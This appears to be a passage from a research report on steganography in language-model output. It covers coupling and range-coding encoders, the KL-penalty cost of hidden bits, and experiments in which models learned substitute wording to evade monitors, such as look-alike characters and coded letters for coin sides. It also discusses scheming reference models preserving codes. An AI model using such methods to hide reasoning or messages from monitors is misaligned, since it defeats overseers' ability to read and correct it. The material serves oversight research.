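where H(X,S) is the entropy of the joint distribution. For a given message length and cover distribution, the first two terms are fixed. The best coupling is therefore the one with the lowest joint entropy, which researchers call a minimum-entropy coupling. For the table above the formula gives 1 + 0.971 − 1.361 = 0.610 bits. For the encoder that ignores the bit, the joint entropy is 1.971 and the information is zero.

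### Why entropy limits capacity

The joint entropy H(X,S) is at least H(X), so by the same formula a text can't carry more than H(S), its own entropy. Suppose a writer wants to hide six bits reliably in passages with an entropy of five bits. The 64 equally likely messages would need 64 separate sets of passages, each appearing 1/64 of the time. The passages would then have an entropy of at least six bits, which contradicts the assumption that they have five.

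The coupling in the table carries only 0.61 bits, although the fork has an entropy of 0.971 bits, because it uses a single message bit. When that bit is 1, the encoder makes a private random choice between A and B, and the receiver learns nothing about the message from that choice. If the encoder couples the token with two message bits, it can assign 00 and 01 to A and 11 to B, and randomise only for 10. The token then carries 0.728 bits. With ten message bits, only one of the 1,024 possible values needs a random choice, and the token carries 0.970 bits.

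The receiver can also learn from the encoder's random choices if the two sides share the random numbers. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) describes a method of this kind by Ding and colleagues. Both sides generate the same random number r between 0 and 1. To send a 0, the encoder picks the token whose slice contains r. To send a 1, it picks the token whose slice contains r + 1/2, wrapping round at the end. Each token keeps its probability because both numbers are uniformly random. At the 0.6/0.4 fork, the two numbers fall in different tokens' slices 80% of the time, and the receiver then learns the bit for certain. The scheme therefore conveys 0.8 bits on average for each message bit sent at this fork. The minimum-entropy theorem doesn't apply here, because it covers only encoders whose random draws the receiver can't reproduce. The rate is still below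 the entropy limit of 0.971 bits.

Some positions have almost no entropy, such as one in Yan and Murawaki's example where the next token is nearly certain to be "coli". Older encoders based on Huffman coding, which gives every token a code of whole bits, might assign it the code 0, so random message bits would produce "coli" only half the time. If its true probability were 0.99 and there were one alternative, the divergence at that token would be 0.92 bits. An encoder that preserves the distribution writes "coli" 99% of the time and can hide at most 0.08 bits there.

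Ziegler and colleagues' tests with human readers show that more convincing text also carries fewer hidden bits. Their text was closest to GPT-2's own distribution at a temperature of 1, where it carried about 4 bits per word. Readers could reliably tell it from human sentences until the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.4, where it carried about 1 bit per word. Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution and reduces its entropy, which leaves fewer choices for hiding bits.

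### From one fork to a whole text

A real message has more bits than one token can carry, and a text has far too many possible versions to list in a table. Even for lists of moderate size, finding the coupling with the lowest joint entropy is hard. *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) notes that the problem is strongly NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases exactly in a reasonable time. Fast approximations come within one bit of the minimum. They still preserve the distributions of the message and the text exactly, so a poor approximation hides fewer bits but is no easier to detect.

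Schroeder de Witt and colleagues build a whole text with a procedure called iMEC. The encoder splits the encrypted message into blocks, typically of 10 to 20 bits, and tracks how probable each value of each block would seem to the receiver. At each token it takes the following steps:

1. Pick the block about which the receiver is most uncertain.
2. Compute a low-entropy coupling between the possible values of that block and the model's next tokens.
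3. Draw a token according to the true value of the block.
4. Update the receiver's probabilities for the block in light of that token.

The receiver follows the same steps but reads each token from the text, and at the end picks the most probable value for each block.

In the 0.6/0.4 example, later tokens can settle a bit that the receiver is unsure of. After seeing A, the receiver gives 0 a probability of 5/6, or about 83%. If the next fork has the same probabilities, the encoder always writes B when the bit is 1, and writes A 72% of the time when the bit is 0. Overall, A still appears 60% of the time. If A appears, the receiver knows that the bit is 0. If B appears, the probability of 0 falls to about 58%, and the receiver has to wait for more tokens.

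Schroeder de Witt and colleagues stopped encoding when less than 0.1 bits of uncertainty remained in every block, and they measured an error rate below one in a million bits. They tested their method, iMEC, on GPT-2 text, synthetic speech and small images. Its divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while arithmetic coding and two other methods diverged by many orders of magnitude more. In about 3% of runs, arithmetic coding seemed to get stuck in an infinite loop.

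Larger blocks carried more bits per token but took much longer to process. Coupling 10-bit blocks took about a tenth as long as running the model, while coupling 20-bit blocks took about ten times as long as running it.

### Range coding

Yan and Murawaki's method narrows a single interval, as arithmetic coding does, but removes the distortion. It uses range coding, which represents the message as a whole number. A four-bit message is a number from 0 to 15, and the interval runs from 0 to 16. If tokens A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, A takes the part from 0 to 9.6. The message 5 falls in that part, so the encoder would write A.

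In this plain form, range coding has two flaws. First, ten of the sixteen messages (those from 0 to 9) lead to A, so A appears 62.5% of the time instead of 60%. This error shrinks quickly as the message gets longer. With 128-bit messages on GPT-2, the average divergence was about 10⁻¹⁴ bits per token. Second, the message supplies all the randomness, so encoding the same bits twice after the same prompt produces the same text.

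Yan and Murawaki's solution is to shift the message by a random amount before each token. The sender and receiver generate the same shifts from their shared key. Suppose the first shift is 0.3 of the interval's width, or 4.8. The message moves from 5 to 9.8, which lies in B's part, so the encoder writes B. A message that would pass the end of the interval wraps round to the beginning. Because the shift is uniformly random, the shifted message is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, so each token appears with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The encoder then repeats the process within the chosen part. To recover the message from the complete text, the receiver takes the midpoint of the final interval, undoes the shifts in reverse order and rounds to the nearest whole number.

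The table shows Yan and Murawaki's results for 128-bit messages. They used a temperature of 1 and the whole vocabulary. Llama-2-7b is a larger model that Meta released in 2023.

| Model and method | Average KL (bits per token) | Hidden bits per token | Share of entropy used | Speed (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, arithmetic coding | 0.00195 | 5.86 | 99.8% | 1,025 |
| GPT-2, iMEC | 0 | 4.16 | 71.4% | 27 |
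| GPT-2, range coding with shifts | 0 | 5.93 | 100.0% | 1,555 |
| Llama-2-7b, arithmetic coding | 0.00069 | 3.53 | 100.3% | 104 |
| Llama-2-7b, iMEC | 0 | 2.48 | 72.4% | 10 |
| Llama-2-7b, range coding with shifts | 0 | 3.57 | 101.4% | 146 |

The zeros come from proofs rather than measurements, and the proof for range coding assumes uniformly random shifts. In practice, the shifts come from a short key, so the complete scheme has only computational security. The shares above 100% are a sampling effect, since no method can exceed the entropy on average.

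At these rates, a 128-bit message fits in about 22 tokens from GPT-2 or 36 from Llama-2-7b. The encoder also handled messages of 8,192 bits, which took 13.5 seconds on GPT-2.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that iMEC with 20-bit blocks carried more bits per token than arithmetic coding on all three kinds of realistic data, whereas Yan and Murawaki, testing under different conditions, found that it carried about 30% fewer. In their GPT-2 tests, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues limited the choice to the 40 most likely tokens or to a set covering most of the probability, and they tuned each method for 80-bit messages. Neither comparison shows which method would do better under other conditions, but both show that computing couplings over a large vocabulary takes a lot of computation.

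Yan and Murawaki also trained standard text classifiers to separate stegotext from ordinary model output. The classifiers' accuracy was between 47.7% and 52.6%, about the same as guessing. This test is a useful check for gross faults in the software, but it adds little to the proof because a classifier can miss a real difference.

### Failures in practice

A proof of zero divergence assumes that the receiver can reproduce the writer's calculation. With arithmetic coding, range coding and iMEC, the receiver needs the key and the writer's model, prompt, temperature and vocabulary limits. For range coding, the receiver must also know the message's length in advance. If the writer's prompt included a document the receiver had never seen, the receiver would divide the interval differently from the first token and recover nonsense.

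Identical software may not be enough for the receiver to recover the message, because the same model can produce slightly different probabilities on different hardware, as Yan and Murawaki warn. Those probabilities set the boundaries that every later step depends on. If the sender and receiver disagree about the first boundary by one part in ten million, the receiver can trust only about the first 23 bits of the message, whether it is 30 bits long or 8,000.

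Decoding can also fail because people send text, not tokens. The encoder may have produced "unwanted" as "un" followed by "wanted", while the receiver's tokenizer splits it into "un", "want" and "ed". The receiver then looks up the probability of a token that the encoder never chose. The encoder can avoid this by removing ambiguous tokens from the list before it chooses, but that changes the distribution it is supposed to preserve. Rejection sampling avoids the problem if the hash is computed from the characters of the finished passage.

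The end of the text can also reveal that it contains a hidden message. In the published examples, the encoder stops as soon as it has hidden the whole message, often mid-sentence. One of Ziegler and colleagues' passages ends with "and he also", and one of Yan and Murawaki's ends with "The first thing". A warden who expects finished letters would find this odd, even though each token has the right probability. Yan and Murawaki's classifier tests would not have revealed the problem, because the tests used ordinary texts cut to the same length, and their security proof treats the stopping point only informally. A more careful encoder would continue to a natural ending. If the model ended the text too early, the encoder would have to hide the rest of the message in another text.

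### Who controls the draw

In all of these experiments, the language model only supplies samples or probabilities, as it would for any user. A separate program holds the key, tracks the interval or the blocks, and chooses each token. The range encoder needs higher-precision arithmetic than the model uses, because its interval boundaries must stay accurate to the last bit of the message. So none of the experiments tests whether a language model can hide a message by itself.

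Without such a program, a model using the 0.6/0.4 coupling could not control the sampler. It could only change the probabilities it gives to the sampler according to the bit. Those changes would increase a KL penalty, even though a warden would still see A 60% of the time.

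## What hidden information costs under a KL penalty

When a policy hides a message by shifting its token probabilities, its KL divergence from the reference model rises by at least the information the text carries about the message. The short proof uses a standard identity from information theory. The application below to hidden messages in language-model training, and the KL increases calculated from it, are original work and not published results.

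### Splitting the penalty in two

Let x be a prompt, y the text that the policy writes, and h the value that the text hides. For example, h might be a number in a confidential part of the prompt, or an intermediate result in a calculation. Assume that the reference model ignores h, so it gives each text the same probability π0(y|x) whatever h is. The policy's probability, π(y|x,h), does depend on h. A warden who doesn't know h sees the average over its possible values,

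π̄(y|x) = Σ_h p(h)·π(y|x,h).

The penalty compares π(y|x,h) with π0(y|x). The logarithm of their ratio splits into two parts:

log(π(y|x,h)/π0(y|x)) = log(π(y|x,h)/π̄(y|x)) + log(π̄(y|x)/π0(y|x)).

Now average both sides over h and over the policy's texts. The first part becomes the mutual information between the hidden value H and the text Y, which is how much the text reveals about h to someone who can decode it. The second part becomes the divergence that the warden sees. So

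E_h KL(π(·|x,h)‖π0(·|x)) = I(H;Y|x) + KL(π̄(·|x)‖π0(·|x)).

Perfect security makes only the second term zero. The first term is zero only if the text carries no information about h.

We can check this with the coupling from the previous section, which links a random bit to a choice between token A, with probability 0.6, and token B, with probability 0.4. When the bit is 0, the policy always writes A, and the divergence is log₂(1/0.6), or 0.737 bits. When the bit is 1, it writes A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and the divergence is 0.483 bits. Averaged over both values of the bit, the warden still sees A 60% of the time, and the divergence is 0.610 bits, which equals the information the token carries about the bit.

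| Policy at the 0.6/0.4 fork | Information carried (bits) | Divergence the warden sees (bits) | Average divergence in the penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the coupling | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 |
| Writes A for 0 and B for 1 | 1 | 0.029 | 1.029 |

Encrypting the message doesn't reduce the KL penalty for hiding it. The policy computes the encrypted bits from the message and the key, and its text depends on those bits. A warden without the key learns nothing about the message, but the text carries as much information about the encrypted bits as it would about an unencrypted message of the same length.

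*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses the same identity to train agents that pursue goals. In its games, an agent called Alice knows which goal will earn a reward, and an observer called Bob has to infer it from her moves. Strouse and colleagues measure what her moves reveal by the average KL divergence between her policy for the current goal and a "base policy" that averages over all goals. This divergence equals the information because the second term is zero when her policy is compared with her own average.

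Strouse and colleagues add this quantity to Alice's reward if she should help Bob and subtract it if she should compete with him. Subtracting it makes her moves depend less on the goal, so they reveal less to Bob. Steganography instead keeps the information in the moves and relies on the observer being unable to read it. Their measure counts all the information the moves carry about the goal, even if Bob lacks the computing power to extract it.

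A developer's reference model is fixed and generally differs from the policy's average. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) also uses a fixed reference. Its agent turns its goal into an internal code, and averaging that code over all possible goals is often impractical, so the penalty measures divergence from a fixed distribution instead. This penalty is never smaller than the information the code carries about the goal, because the difference between the two is itself a KL divergence, which can't be negative.

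### The minimum price of a message

The identity gives an average over messages, and a similar argument gives the smallest KL divergence from the reference model at which a policy can always convey a particular message h. Let q be the probability that a text from the reference model decodes to h. A policy that always conveys h can write only texts that decode to h. Its divergence is smallest when it keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for those texts and rescales them to add up to one. Each text is then 1/q times as probable as under the reference model, so the divergence is −ln q nats. Any other distribution over the same texts has a larger divergence, by exactly its KL divergence from the rescaled one.

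If the reference model's texts decode equally often to each of 2^n messages, q is 2^(−n) and sending a message requires a KL divergence of n·ln 2 nats, or 0.693 nats per bit. A code can lower the KL required for some messages only by raising it for others, because the values of q can't add up to more than one. If all 2^n messages are equally likely to be sent, the average KL required is at least n·ln 2 nats under any code.

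Korbak and colleagues describe a policy of this lowest-KL kind for a chatbot that must never curse. It removes every text that contains a curse and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the reference model curses in one text out of 100, q is 0.99 and the KL divergence is 0.01 nats. Hiding a particular 20-bit message restricts the policy to about one text in a million, so the divergence is 13.9 nats. A KL penalty therefore strongly discourages a policy from always doing something rare, while barely penalizing it for avoiding something rare.

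The rejection-sampling encoder that keeps drawing until the hash matches also produces this minimum-KL distribution, but it needs repeated draws. A policy that learned to write the matching text directly would need only one draw, but would incur a KL penalty of 13.9 nats for 20 bits.

Occasional decoding errors reduce the minimum KL divergence only slightly. If the policy's text decodes to the right 20-bit message 90% of the time, the data-processing inequality still gives a minimum of 12.2 nats.

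### Four cases with different answers

Claims about whether hidden messages escape a KL penalty often depend on who measures the divergence and what they compare.

| Situation | Divergence due to hiding n random bits |
|---|---|
| A reader without the key compares finished texts with the reference model's output | Can be zero |
| Training code compares the policy's probabilities with those of a reference model that ignores the bits | At least n·ln 2 nats on average |
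| A separate program encodes the bits after the model has computed its probabilities | Exactly zero |
| The reference model already hides the same bits in the same way | Zero |

The KL is zero for an outside reader only if that reader cannot hold h fixed. If a developer runs the policy many times on one prompt with the same hidden value and key, the texts are samples from π(·|x,h), not from the average over h. At the 0.6/0.4 fork, A would then appear every time if the hidden bit is 0.

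The training code measures divergence using the policy's own probabilities, which depend on the hidden bit. If the policy is certain to write A where the reference model gives A a probability of 0.6, that token adds 0.511 nats to the measured divergence, even though A is the more common token and looks ordinary.

The KL penalty discourages hiding information only if the code implements it correctly. Shah and colleagues show that the simplest estimate of the divergence works as intended when a developer subtracts it from the reward. If the developer adds it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, the estimate's average gradient is zero. The measured divergence would still rise as the policy learned to hide information, but on average the penalty would do nothing to reduce it.

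When a separate program does the encoding, as in Yan and Murawaki's encoder, the model never receives the message. If the policy and the reference model are identical, the ratio of their probabilities is one at every token, whichever token the program picks. Sokota and colleagues similarly hid messages in the moves of games based on Cartpole and Pong. They trained policies that scored perfectly in 100 out of 100 games, then used couplings to choose moves that encoded messages written by GPT-2, and the expected score stayed perfect.

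A KL penalty during training could not have discouraged those messages, because they were encoded after training. The zero KL in this case therefore shows a risk from people who control the sampling software.

### Flawed reference models

The remaining zero in the table is more worrying for a developer because it can arise without tampering. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference model has often already been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. If the reference model learned a hidden code at that stage, the policy can keep using it without incurring a KL penalty.

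Suppose the reference model writes "upon" 95% of the time when a hidden bit is 0 and 5% of the time when it is 1. A policy that keeps this code has zero divergence from the reference model. A policy that removes it by writing "upon" half the time, whatever the bit, has a divergence of 0.83 nats at each such word choice. If the reference model instead wrote "upon" half the time and the policy learned the code, the divergence would be only 0.49 nats. The penalty in this example is therefore larger for removing the code than for learning it.

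*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the penalised objective as a Bayesian update, with the pre-trained model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. If the reward depends only on the final answer, and the hidden code doesn't affect that answer, the reward provides no evidence against the code, so the optimal policy keeps it.

The worst reference model would be a scheming one, which pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. If such a model already used a code to pass information to copies of itself, later training with a KL penalty would help preserve the code. A low measured divergence would then mean only that the policy still behaved like the scheming model.

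Using a smaller, less capable reference model reduces this risk, since it is less likely to have learned a sophisticated code. The information term in the identity doesn't depend on the reference model, as long as that model ignores the hidden value, so hidden bits add the same amount to the KL divergence. But a capable policy writes differently from a weak model for many legitimate reasons, which makes the second term larger. If the developer lowers β to allow for those differences, each hidden bit reduces the reward by less.

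A KL penalty also constrains a policy less if the reference model changes during training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, limits the KL divergence at each step even without an explicit penalty. This limit is measured from the policy just before the update, so it slows change without limiting the total, and a policy could still learn a code through many small updates. Similarly, if a developer periodically replaces the reference model with the latest version of the policy, any code the policy has learned by then no longer incurs a KL penalty.

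### What a reward can buy

If the reference model ignores the hidden value, a 20-bit message, which is enough to pick one item out of a million, adds 13.9 nats of KL divergence, or 0.028 nats per token in a 500-token text. If the penalty uses the summed divergence and β is 0.02, the message lowers the objective by 0.28 points. One extra point of reward, such as the point for a correct answer, would offset the penalty on 50 nats, or about 72 bits.

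| β, with summed divergence | Cost of 20 hidden bits, in points of reward | Hidden bits that one point pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 1,443 |
| 0.02 | 0.28 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 14 |
| 1 | 13.9 | 1.4 |

At β = 0.001, one point of reward offsets the KL penalty on more hidden bits than a typical chatbot answer can hold, judging by the average entropy of 783 bits that Roger and Greenblatt measured in one set of answers. The length of the text would then limit the message more than the penalty would. The penalty is even weaker when it is averaged over tokens. With β = 0.02, the averaged penalty for hiding 20 bits in a 500-token text is about 0.0006 points.

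The optimal policy switches abruptly from hiding to not hiding near the break-even point. Suppose a text earns one point if it conveys the right n-bit message and nothing otherwise, the KL penalty is summed, and β is 0.02. The optimal policy then conveys a 60-bit message 99.98% of the time, a 72-bit message 52% of the time and an 80-bit message 0.4% of the time.

Even if the optimal policy uses the code, training might never find it. The reference model would write a text that conveyed a given 60-bit message about once in 10^18 attempts, so a policy starting from it would almost never get the reward that is supposed to reinforce the behaviour. It would have to learn the code in smaller steps, with some reward along the way. Roger and Greenblatt similarly say that models might learn steganography if they can "explore their way into it".

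Useful hidden values can be much smaller. In Roger and Greenblatt's example, the model records one of 18 election years in its opening sentence. If the reference model always opened with one of these 18 sentences, each equally often, the choice would add ln 18, or 2.9 nats, of KL divergence. In practice, it would rarely use any of them. If only one answer in 1,000 opened with any of the 18, the divergence would rise to 9.8 nats, a penalty of 0.20 points at β = 0.02. A code built from wording that the reference model already uses therefore adds much less KL divergence than an arbitrary one.

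Hidden step-by-step reasoning can incur a larger KL penalty than a single hidden message. Suppose a policy tracks whether a running total is even or odd over 100 inputs and records the result of each step in one hidden bit. The reference model's text would match all 100 bits with probability 2^(−100), so the KL divergence is 69.3 nats, which gives a penalty of 1.39 points at β = 0.02. That exceeds the reward for a correct answer worth one point. The policy could reduce the penalty by doing several steps internally between hidden bits, if it is able to. At this β, a summed penalty can exceed the reward gained from a long hidden calculation while remaining below the reward gained from a short hidden message.

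An agent penalised for using information may still use it. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a T-shaped maze whose goal may be at either end of the crossbar. The agent can walk along the stem by habit and needs to use the goal's location only at the junction. Similarly, a penalised policy could write most of its text as the reference model would and incur a penalty only at the few points where a hidden value raised its reward.

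A policy may also hide information only on rare prompts. If it hides 20 bits on one prompt in 1,000, the average divergence over all prompts rises by just 0.014 nats per text, and a developer who tracks only the average would probably miss it. On the prompt where the policy hides the message, however, the divergence still rises by 13.9 nats, and the extra reward must be large enough to offset the penalty for that increase.

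### Stating a thought openly

A policy that needs to record an intermediate result can also state it openly. The same formula gives the KL this adds, which is −ln of the probability that the reference model would have stated the result openly after the same prompt. If the result is 84 and the reference model would write "84" at this step 90% of the time, stating it openly adds 0.11 nats. Hiding it as a seven-bit number adds 4.85 nats, about 46 times as much.

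Hiding a thought can add less KL divergence than stating it openly if the reference model would hardly ever produce the statement. Suppose a policy has detected that it can pass a test by exploiting a flaw, and a statement of this would appear in one in a million of the reference model's texts. Stating it openly adds 13.8 nats to the KL divergence. A one-bit signal that means "the flaw is there", hidden in a choice between two equally likely words, adds 0.69 nats.

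A monitor can add to the penalty for openness. If it deducts one point whenever it detects the policy mentioning the flaw, and β is 0.02, the deduction lowers the objective as much as another 50 nats of KL. Hiding is then better for any message of up to about 92 bits, if the policy can hide it and the monitor misses it.

| How the policy conveys the thought | Price in nats, at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|
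| Openly states a result that the reference model would state 90% of the time | 0.11 |
| Hides the same result in seven bits | 4.85 |
| Openly states something that the reference model would state once in a million texts | 13.8 |
| Makes the same open statement and loses one point to a monitor | 63.8 |
| Signals it with one hidden bit | 0.69 |

Roger and Greenblatt describe two ways training might favour hidden steps over open ones. Open steps may make the answer too long, or they may lead to the right answer but not be what the user expects to see. Either could lower the reward, and hiding the steps would avoid that loss.

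Without such pressure, models usually reason openly. A model solving an ordinary mathematics problem has an easy, familiar way to write down its intermediate results, and a KL penalty against a reference model that also writes them down encourages it to keep doing so. The penalty does much less to encourage openness about thoughts that the reference model would not have expressed.

### Ray's argument and Pope's objection

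The idea that a KL penalty might encourage steganography goes back at least to Ray's *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2022). Ray considers a model that sees a useful clue at the first step of a long piece of reasoning but loses access to it later. Developers sample many chains of thought and train the model on those that lead to correct answers, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model.

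At first, the model chooses randomly between "I'm hungry" and "My stomach is grumbling". In the successful examples, some wordings will happen to coincide with the clue, and training will strengthen that connection. Ray calls the many ways of expressing the same content the "null space" of language. He argues that the KL penalty would push hidden information into this space, where the model would not be penalised for it. Training selects whatever wording happens to improve the answers, so the model doesn't need to intend to deceive.

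The researcher Quintin Pope objected in the comments. His first explanation misdescribed KL divergence, and he soon withdrew it, but his corrected version is right. If the reference model is equally likely to write "My stomach is grumbling" or "I could use a snack", and the policy always writes the first, the policy is penalized for a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, even though readers see no difference in meaning.

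Ray accepted that any change to the distribution counts toward the KL penalty, but replied that legitimate learning changes the distribution too, and developers already expect some divergence when a model improves at a task. He therefore argued more narrowly that hiding information adds the least divergence where the reference model is uncertain, that training will push hidden information there, and that the developer won't be able to tell the resulting divergence from the divergence caused by better performance.

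Ray is right about uncertain positions, except that they do not lower the minimum KL divergence per hidden bit. They only have room for more bits at that minimum. Suppose the policy must convey one whole bit by choosing between two tokens. If the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 0.693 nats whichever token the policy chooses. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.01 nats for the common token and 4.61 for the rare one, for an average of 2.31 nats. But a coupling that hides only a small fraction of a bit at this second position still adds just 0.693 nats per bit.

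Pope expected training to affect the content of the text more than its grammar. He argued that language models learn grammar early and thoroughly but are slower to learn to produce coherent ideas. A KL penalty should therefore constrain grammar more than ideas, and the easiest way to pass on useful information would be to change what the text says. Calculating the minimum KL divergence needed to hide information doesn't settle this disagreement, because choosing between two equally likely examples adds the same divergence as choosing between two equally likely synonyms. The answer depends on which kind of choice is easier for a real model to learn and use.

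Ray's point about legitimate learning is stronger. Bai and colleagues, cited by Korbak and colleagues, found that average reward during training from human feedback rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose reward in some run equals 0.2 times that square root, and β is 0.02. Reward minus the KL penalty is then highest at 25 nats, where the reward is 1. If the policy also hides 20 bits without changing its average distribution, the total KL divergence rises to 38.9 nats. A developer who saw only that total would have no reason to attribute 13.9 nats of it to a hidden message.

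Pope suggested comparing the two models' predictions token by token to see whether they disagree about substance or about odd details of grammar. He also proposed a heavier penalty on changes to punctuation, common function words and synonyms. Ray found the penalty idea interesting, but said of the comparison that it would always show some disagreement of both kinds, because training alters every prediction to some degree.

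The identity suggests a more direct check for a developer who suspects that a policy is hiding a particular value. The developer can run the policy on prompts that differ only in that value, then compare the probabilities it gives to text under each prompt with their average across the prompts. This estimates the information term without the divergence due to general improvement. The check works only if the developer guesses which value to vary. It would also pick up open statements of the value and ordinary changes in the answer, so someone would still have to examine how the texts differed.

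### What a penalty can rule out

The identity also lets a developer use a measured divergence as an upper limit on hidden information. If the summed divergence averages 10 nats, a text carries on average at most 14.4 bits about any value that the reference model's output does not depend on, whatever code or key is used. At 0.1 nats the limit is 0.14 bits, too little to convey one bit reliably in every text. The limit is much looser for a run that diverges from its reference model by hundreds of nats, and because it applies to the average, it only weakly constrains what happens on rare prompts.

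When a KL penalty is implemented correctly and the reference model doesn't use the code, every hidden bit increases the penalty, even if the policy hides it by choosing between equivalent wordings. The penalty still cannot rule out a hidden message whose benefit exceeds that increase. Short messages can meet this condition at small values of β, and they meet it more easily if the training code averages the divergence over tokens or if a monitor penalises stating the information openly. If the reference model already uses the code, the text can contain hidden information even at zero divergence.

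## Hidden messages and disguised wording learned in training

The previous section calculated the KL cost of a hidden message but did not address whether a model would learn to send one. Researchers have tested this by training models under conditions that reward hidden or altered wording, without an external program to do the encoding.

According to Schulz and colleagues, *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew et al., 2024) showed that steganographic messaging can emerge when reinforcement learning pits a model against a monitor. *TrojanStego* (2025) studies models that an attacker has deliberately fine-tuned to leak private information in their text, so the leak is not a side effect of training. In most of the other experiments, the models only changed their wording, and a careful reader could often still tell what they meant.

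### Private meanings in an image game

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained two small neural networks to play a guessing game. A speaker described one of two pictures, and a listener had to pick the right one from the description. Both earned a reward when the listener succeeded. The speaker started as a captioning model trained on human captions, and the listener learned alongside it. The researchers then put people in the listener's place to see whether they understood the messages as well as the trained listener did.

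| Speaker | Trained listener correct | Human listener correct |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model before reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Reward training without a KL term | 82% | 62% |
| Reward training with a KL term | 79% | 69% |
| Chooses among human captions; only the chooser learns | 88% | 92% |
| Chooses among human captions; both players' image networks also learn | 96% | 88% |

The speaker trained without a KL term stopped writing fluent English, and one of its messages mostly repeated the word "camping". With the term, the speaker wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is fluent but wrong about the picture. People understood this speaker better than the one without the term, but not as well as the captioning model that had never been trained for reward.

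The last two rows of the table are closer to steganography. The speaker saw both pictures and could only pick one of up to five captions that people had written for the target, so every message was fluent and true. When both players' image networks could adapt, the trained listener succeeded 8 percentage points more often than people did. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess, but the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that the two networks had settled on a meaning beyond the sentence's literal one.

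An agreement like this adds little KL divergence, and a fluency test would not detect it. For example, a speaker that always picks a particular one of five equally likely captions diverges by ln 5, or 1.61 nats, from one that picks at random.

An earlier study, *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), used a translation game and rewarded agents for writing text to which a language model assigned high probability. This reduced the drift somewhat but did not preserve the meanings of words, and the agents overused common grammatical words. A reward for likelihood alone is highest for the single most probable text. A KL penalty also favours likely text, but it penalises the policy for concentrating its probability on a few texts, so it should partly avoid this overuse.

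Words can also change meaning in text that only the model uses. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) show an example from a small Llama model trained on school arithmetic, where the reasoning confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not favour using the right word in the reasoning.

### Replacing forbidden words

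In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct answers and deducted reward whenever a simple text search found a string from a forbidden list in its chain of thought. The prompts did not suggest using a code.

Skaf and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters, in two of their three tasks. In the multiplication task, the model had to break a problem such as 234 × 789 into smaller steps. When they banned the asterisk, the model wrote "times". When they banned seven strings, including "times", it switched to a typesetting command for a raised dot. After they asked a chatbot for synonyms and banned about 70 of them, the model used another Unicode character that looks almost exactly like an asterisk.

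An earlier account of the same project, *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, describes a similar result on a logic puzzle about imaginary creatures called tumpuses. With that word banned, the model misspelled it as "tumpsus". The two accounts share the coin-flip and multiplication experiments, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other.

The coin-flip task left less room for synonyms. The model had to name the final side of a coin, given the starting side and whether each later flip matched the one before. The filter penalised "Heads" and "Tails", and later "H" and "T" as well. In successful runs the model used other letters, such as R for heads and L for tails. Other runs used S and D, or P and D, and one used look-alike characters for H and T that the filter did not penalise.

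Skaf and colleagues tested whether the model was using these letters. They wrote the start of its chain of thought, with a fixed letter after the first flip, and let the model continue. Over 320 problems, accuracy fell from 98% to 56% when the letter was R and to 55% when it was L. When they supplied only "Flip 1:" and let the model choose the letter, accuracy stayed at 98%. A fixed letter should be right about half the time. If the model did as well as usual in those cases, it reached the right answer after a wrong letter only about 13% of the time. The model was therefore using the letters in its calculation.

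The third task tested whether a model that had learned to substitute penalised words would also substitute words that the filter had never penalised. GenPRM-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, read stories and answered questions about what the characters knew or believed. Training penalised it for writing the characters' names in its reasoning. Skaf and colleagues then tested it on stories with names that had not appeared in training. It avoided many of those names too, using nicknames, initials, unusual capitalisation, Chinese text or different names instead. Its scores on the questions stayed roughly level during training, apart from an early dip when it almost stopped using names.

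This is good evidence that the avoidance generalised, but weaker evidence for a general code. The model could already do the task reasonably well before training, and Skaf and colleagues did not repeat the letter-swapping test on the names. Some of the sample reasoning is also confused. In one answer the model wonders whether "Mixology" is a person, and in others it calls characters "Raz". If one name stands for everybody, it can't help the model track who knows what.

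The wording of the prompt also influenced the substitutes. In early runs, Skaf and colleagues instructed the model to give final answers in lower case, and it began to write characters' names in lower case, which got the names past the filter. The researchers removed all mention of the answer format from later prompts.

Developers also penalise listed words and phrases in real training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty on reflective phrases such as "wait" and "let me think", intended to keep one kind of reasoning out of answers where it did not belong. Mathematics answers sampled near the end of training averaged 7.3 listed phrases in a run without the penalty and 0.6 in the production run. The rate per 1,000 characters fell proportionally less, from 0.75 to 0.21, so much of the difference came from shorter answers. It is impossible to tell from these counts whether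 the model reflected less or used phrases that were not on the list.

### The difficulty of finding a code

The coin-flip result was hard to obtain. Skaf and colleagues tuned the training extensively, then ran it three times with the final settings, for six hours each. The model learned to solve the task while avoiding the filter in only one of the three runs.

Training can reinforce a code only after the model happens to use it. Suppose the model would write R in place of "Heads" once in a million opportunities. With 256 answers in each round of training and six flips in each answer, R would appear about once in 650 rounds. Even then, a single R might raise the answer's reward only slightly, and the rest of the answer might be wrong.

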